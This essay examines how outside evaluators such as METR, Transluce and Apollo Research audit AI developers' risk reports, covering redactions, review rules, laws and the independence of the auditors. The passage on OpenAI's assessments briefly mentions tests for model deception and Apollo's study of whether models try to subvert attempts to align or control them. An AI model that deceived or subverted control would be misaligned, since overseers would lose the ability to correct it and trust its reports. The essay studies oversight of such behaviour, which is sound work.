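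*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it could question how Anthropic had produced the scores but didn't reproduce them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, midway through and before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

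Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing but still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

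Even so, the access revealed a difference between the public and private reports that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the threshold is two, that wording would give readers a very different impression of how close the company was to it.

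On October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact material in agreed categories and decides which material falls into them.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. SecureBio's staff are better placed than METR's to judge who belongs in the comparison group of a biology trial. But SecureBio also created the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic has used to set a threshold, so SecureBio would be reviewing its own work if it audited that threshold.

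METR has also tried studying several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of model launches. This format would suit auditing baselines well because one team could ask every company the same questions, and a developer would find it harder to defend an unusual baseline if its rivals had all chosen another.

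### The review rules in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. That threshold is a multiple of a baseline speed of progress, so by choosing a faster baseline, Anthropic could postpone the required review of its reasoning, including its reasoning about the baseline.

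Because Anthropic relied on a forecast when it declared the threshold met in November, it is unclear whether any current model triggers the rule.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review of any risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers the company selects (Anthropic, 2026). The trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare a report significantly redacted. If the trust were worried about a baseline, it could ask for a review of that section alone, though the policy allows such a review to stay private.

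Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic doesn't restrict what they publish, apart from confidential details, and they may criticise the company's conduct during the review. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and trust consider a report. Until then, a reviewer who finds a bad baseline will usually do so after the decision that relied on it.

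Under the policy, reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They could examine baselines as part of the reasoning, although the policy doesn't list baselines separately. Anthropic also plans to have an outsider check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures. That check could establish whether the board approved an argument from marginal risk, but it could not establish whether the argument was good.

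Reviewers also judge the redactions: how extensive they are, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they matter to any disagreement. METR (2026) applied these criteria in March to a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But in the February risk report, Anthropic summarised much internal evidence without including it, so there were no specific redactions to assess, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company can thus get less scrutiny for evidence it leaves out of a report than for evidence it blacks out. This gap is serious for baselines, because the developer may have run a comparison that would change a reader's mind and not mentioned it. In drug trials, most of the sponsors' advantage seems to have come from unreported results.

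### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations that will examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its review in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, as well as safety documents and many past test transcripts. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves the participating staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

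Transluce controls the text of its report, although OpenAI can request redactions. It will state publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If a developer had used one of its own unreleased models as the baseline, the same restriction could keep half of the comparison out of a published audit. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there.

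Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise. Transluce expects a follow-up with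 broader access in early 2027.

The published plans of Transluce and Apollo Research concern misaligned models. The baseline risk for loss of control is zero, so a baseline auditor has little to do there. Developers have the most choice in setting baselines for misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, and neither plan covers those baselines.

### What laws and agreements require

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must normally have independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company can go without them if its model is similar to a safe reference model, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The code has no general requirement that an outsider check the baseline in an ordinary assessment.

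California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes close to setting the no-AI baseline. The definition leaves out information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore discount dangerous information that is also in a textbook, but not information that is available only from rival chatbots. This exclusion covers only information, not the practical help a model gives someone in using it.

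SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule by reporting an added risk of one point and letting readers wrongly assume that the comparison was with a world without AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows the California law and doesn't require an outside audit either.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has the nearest deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline concerns baselines, but the January standards could cover them, for instance by requiring companies to record the baseline before testing begins.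 Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator may test a model without examining the company's baseline, so a company could keep this pledge without having its baseline audited.

### Who controls the audit

In each of these arrangements the developer invites the assessor. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes a fee, which removes one reason to please the company. Both still depend on the developers for access, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Research on drug trials suggests that a company's control over a study may matter more than its funding. If the same is true of AI audits, control over what the auditor may see and publish matters more than who pays.

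In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. During the Anthropic study, one METR team member was discussing a job at the company and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

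Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, living with or romantically involved with its staff, but it doesn't exclude friends. The field is so small that a ban on friendships might leave no qualified reviewers, so disclosure is probably the best available remedy for now. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't refuse an examiner's request or cancel part of the inspection. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

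The companies' reasons for redaction are partly about safety. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a real danger if one thinks AI is already progressing too quickly, but the argument is also convenient for a company with competitors. Brinsa replies that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence, and that the public saw very little of that evidence and saw it very late. From August until METR's review in November, the public had only Anthropic's own account of its research speed.

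These reasons apply strongly to the baseline for research speed, because a company's past rate of algorithmic progress is itself a trade secret. They are much weaker for misuse baselines. A rival learns nothing about how to train a model from knowing when a company fixed its baseline, which tools it gave a comparison group or how many people dropped out. A developer might reasonably hide the names of the tools that help attackers most, but it could publish nearly everything else a baseline auditor needs.

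### Whether staff can speak freely

Records won't always show that a team considered another baseline and dropped it after seeing the results. When they don't, somebody who was there has to tell the auditor, and people will be reluctant to do that if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI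 told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company must be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, and employees who work with evaluators can break them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be less sure what they can safely tell an assessor.

Existing protections only partly cover employees who talk to outside auditors. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to a private evaluator such as METR. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but a convenient baseline may not breach the policy. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors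 include a section on discussions with employees. Before a baseline audit, the developer and the auditor could agree in writing that staff may discuss specified topics without a manager in the room.
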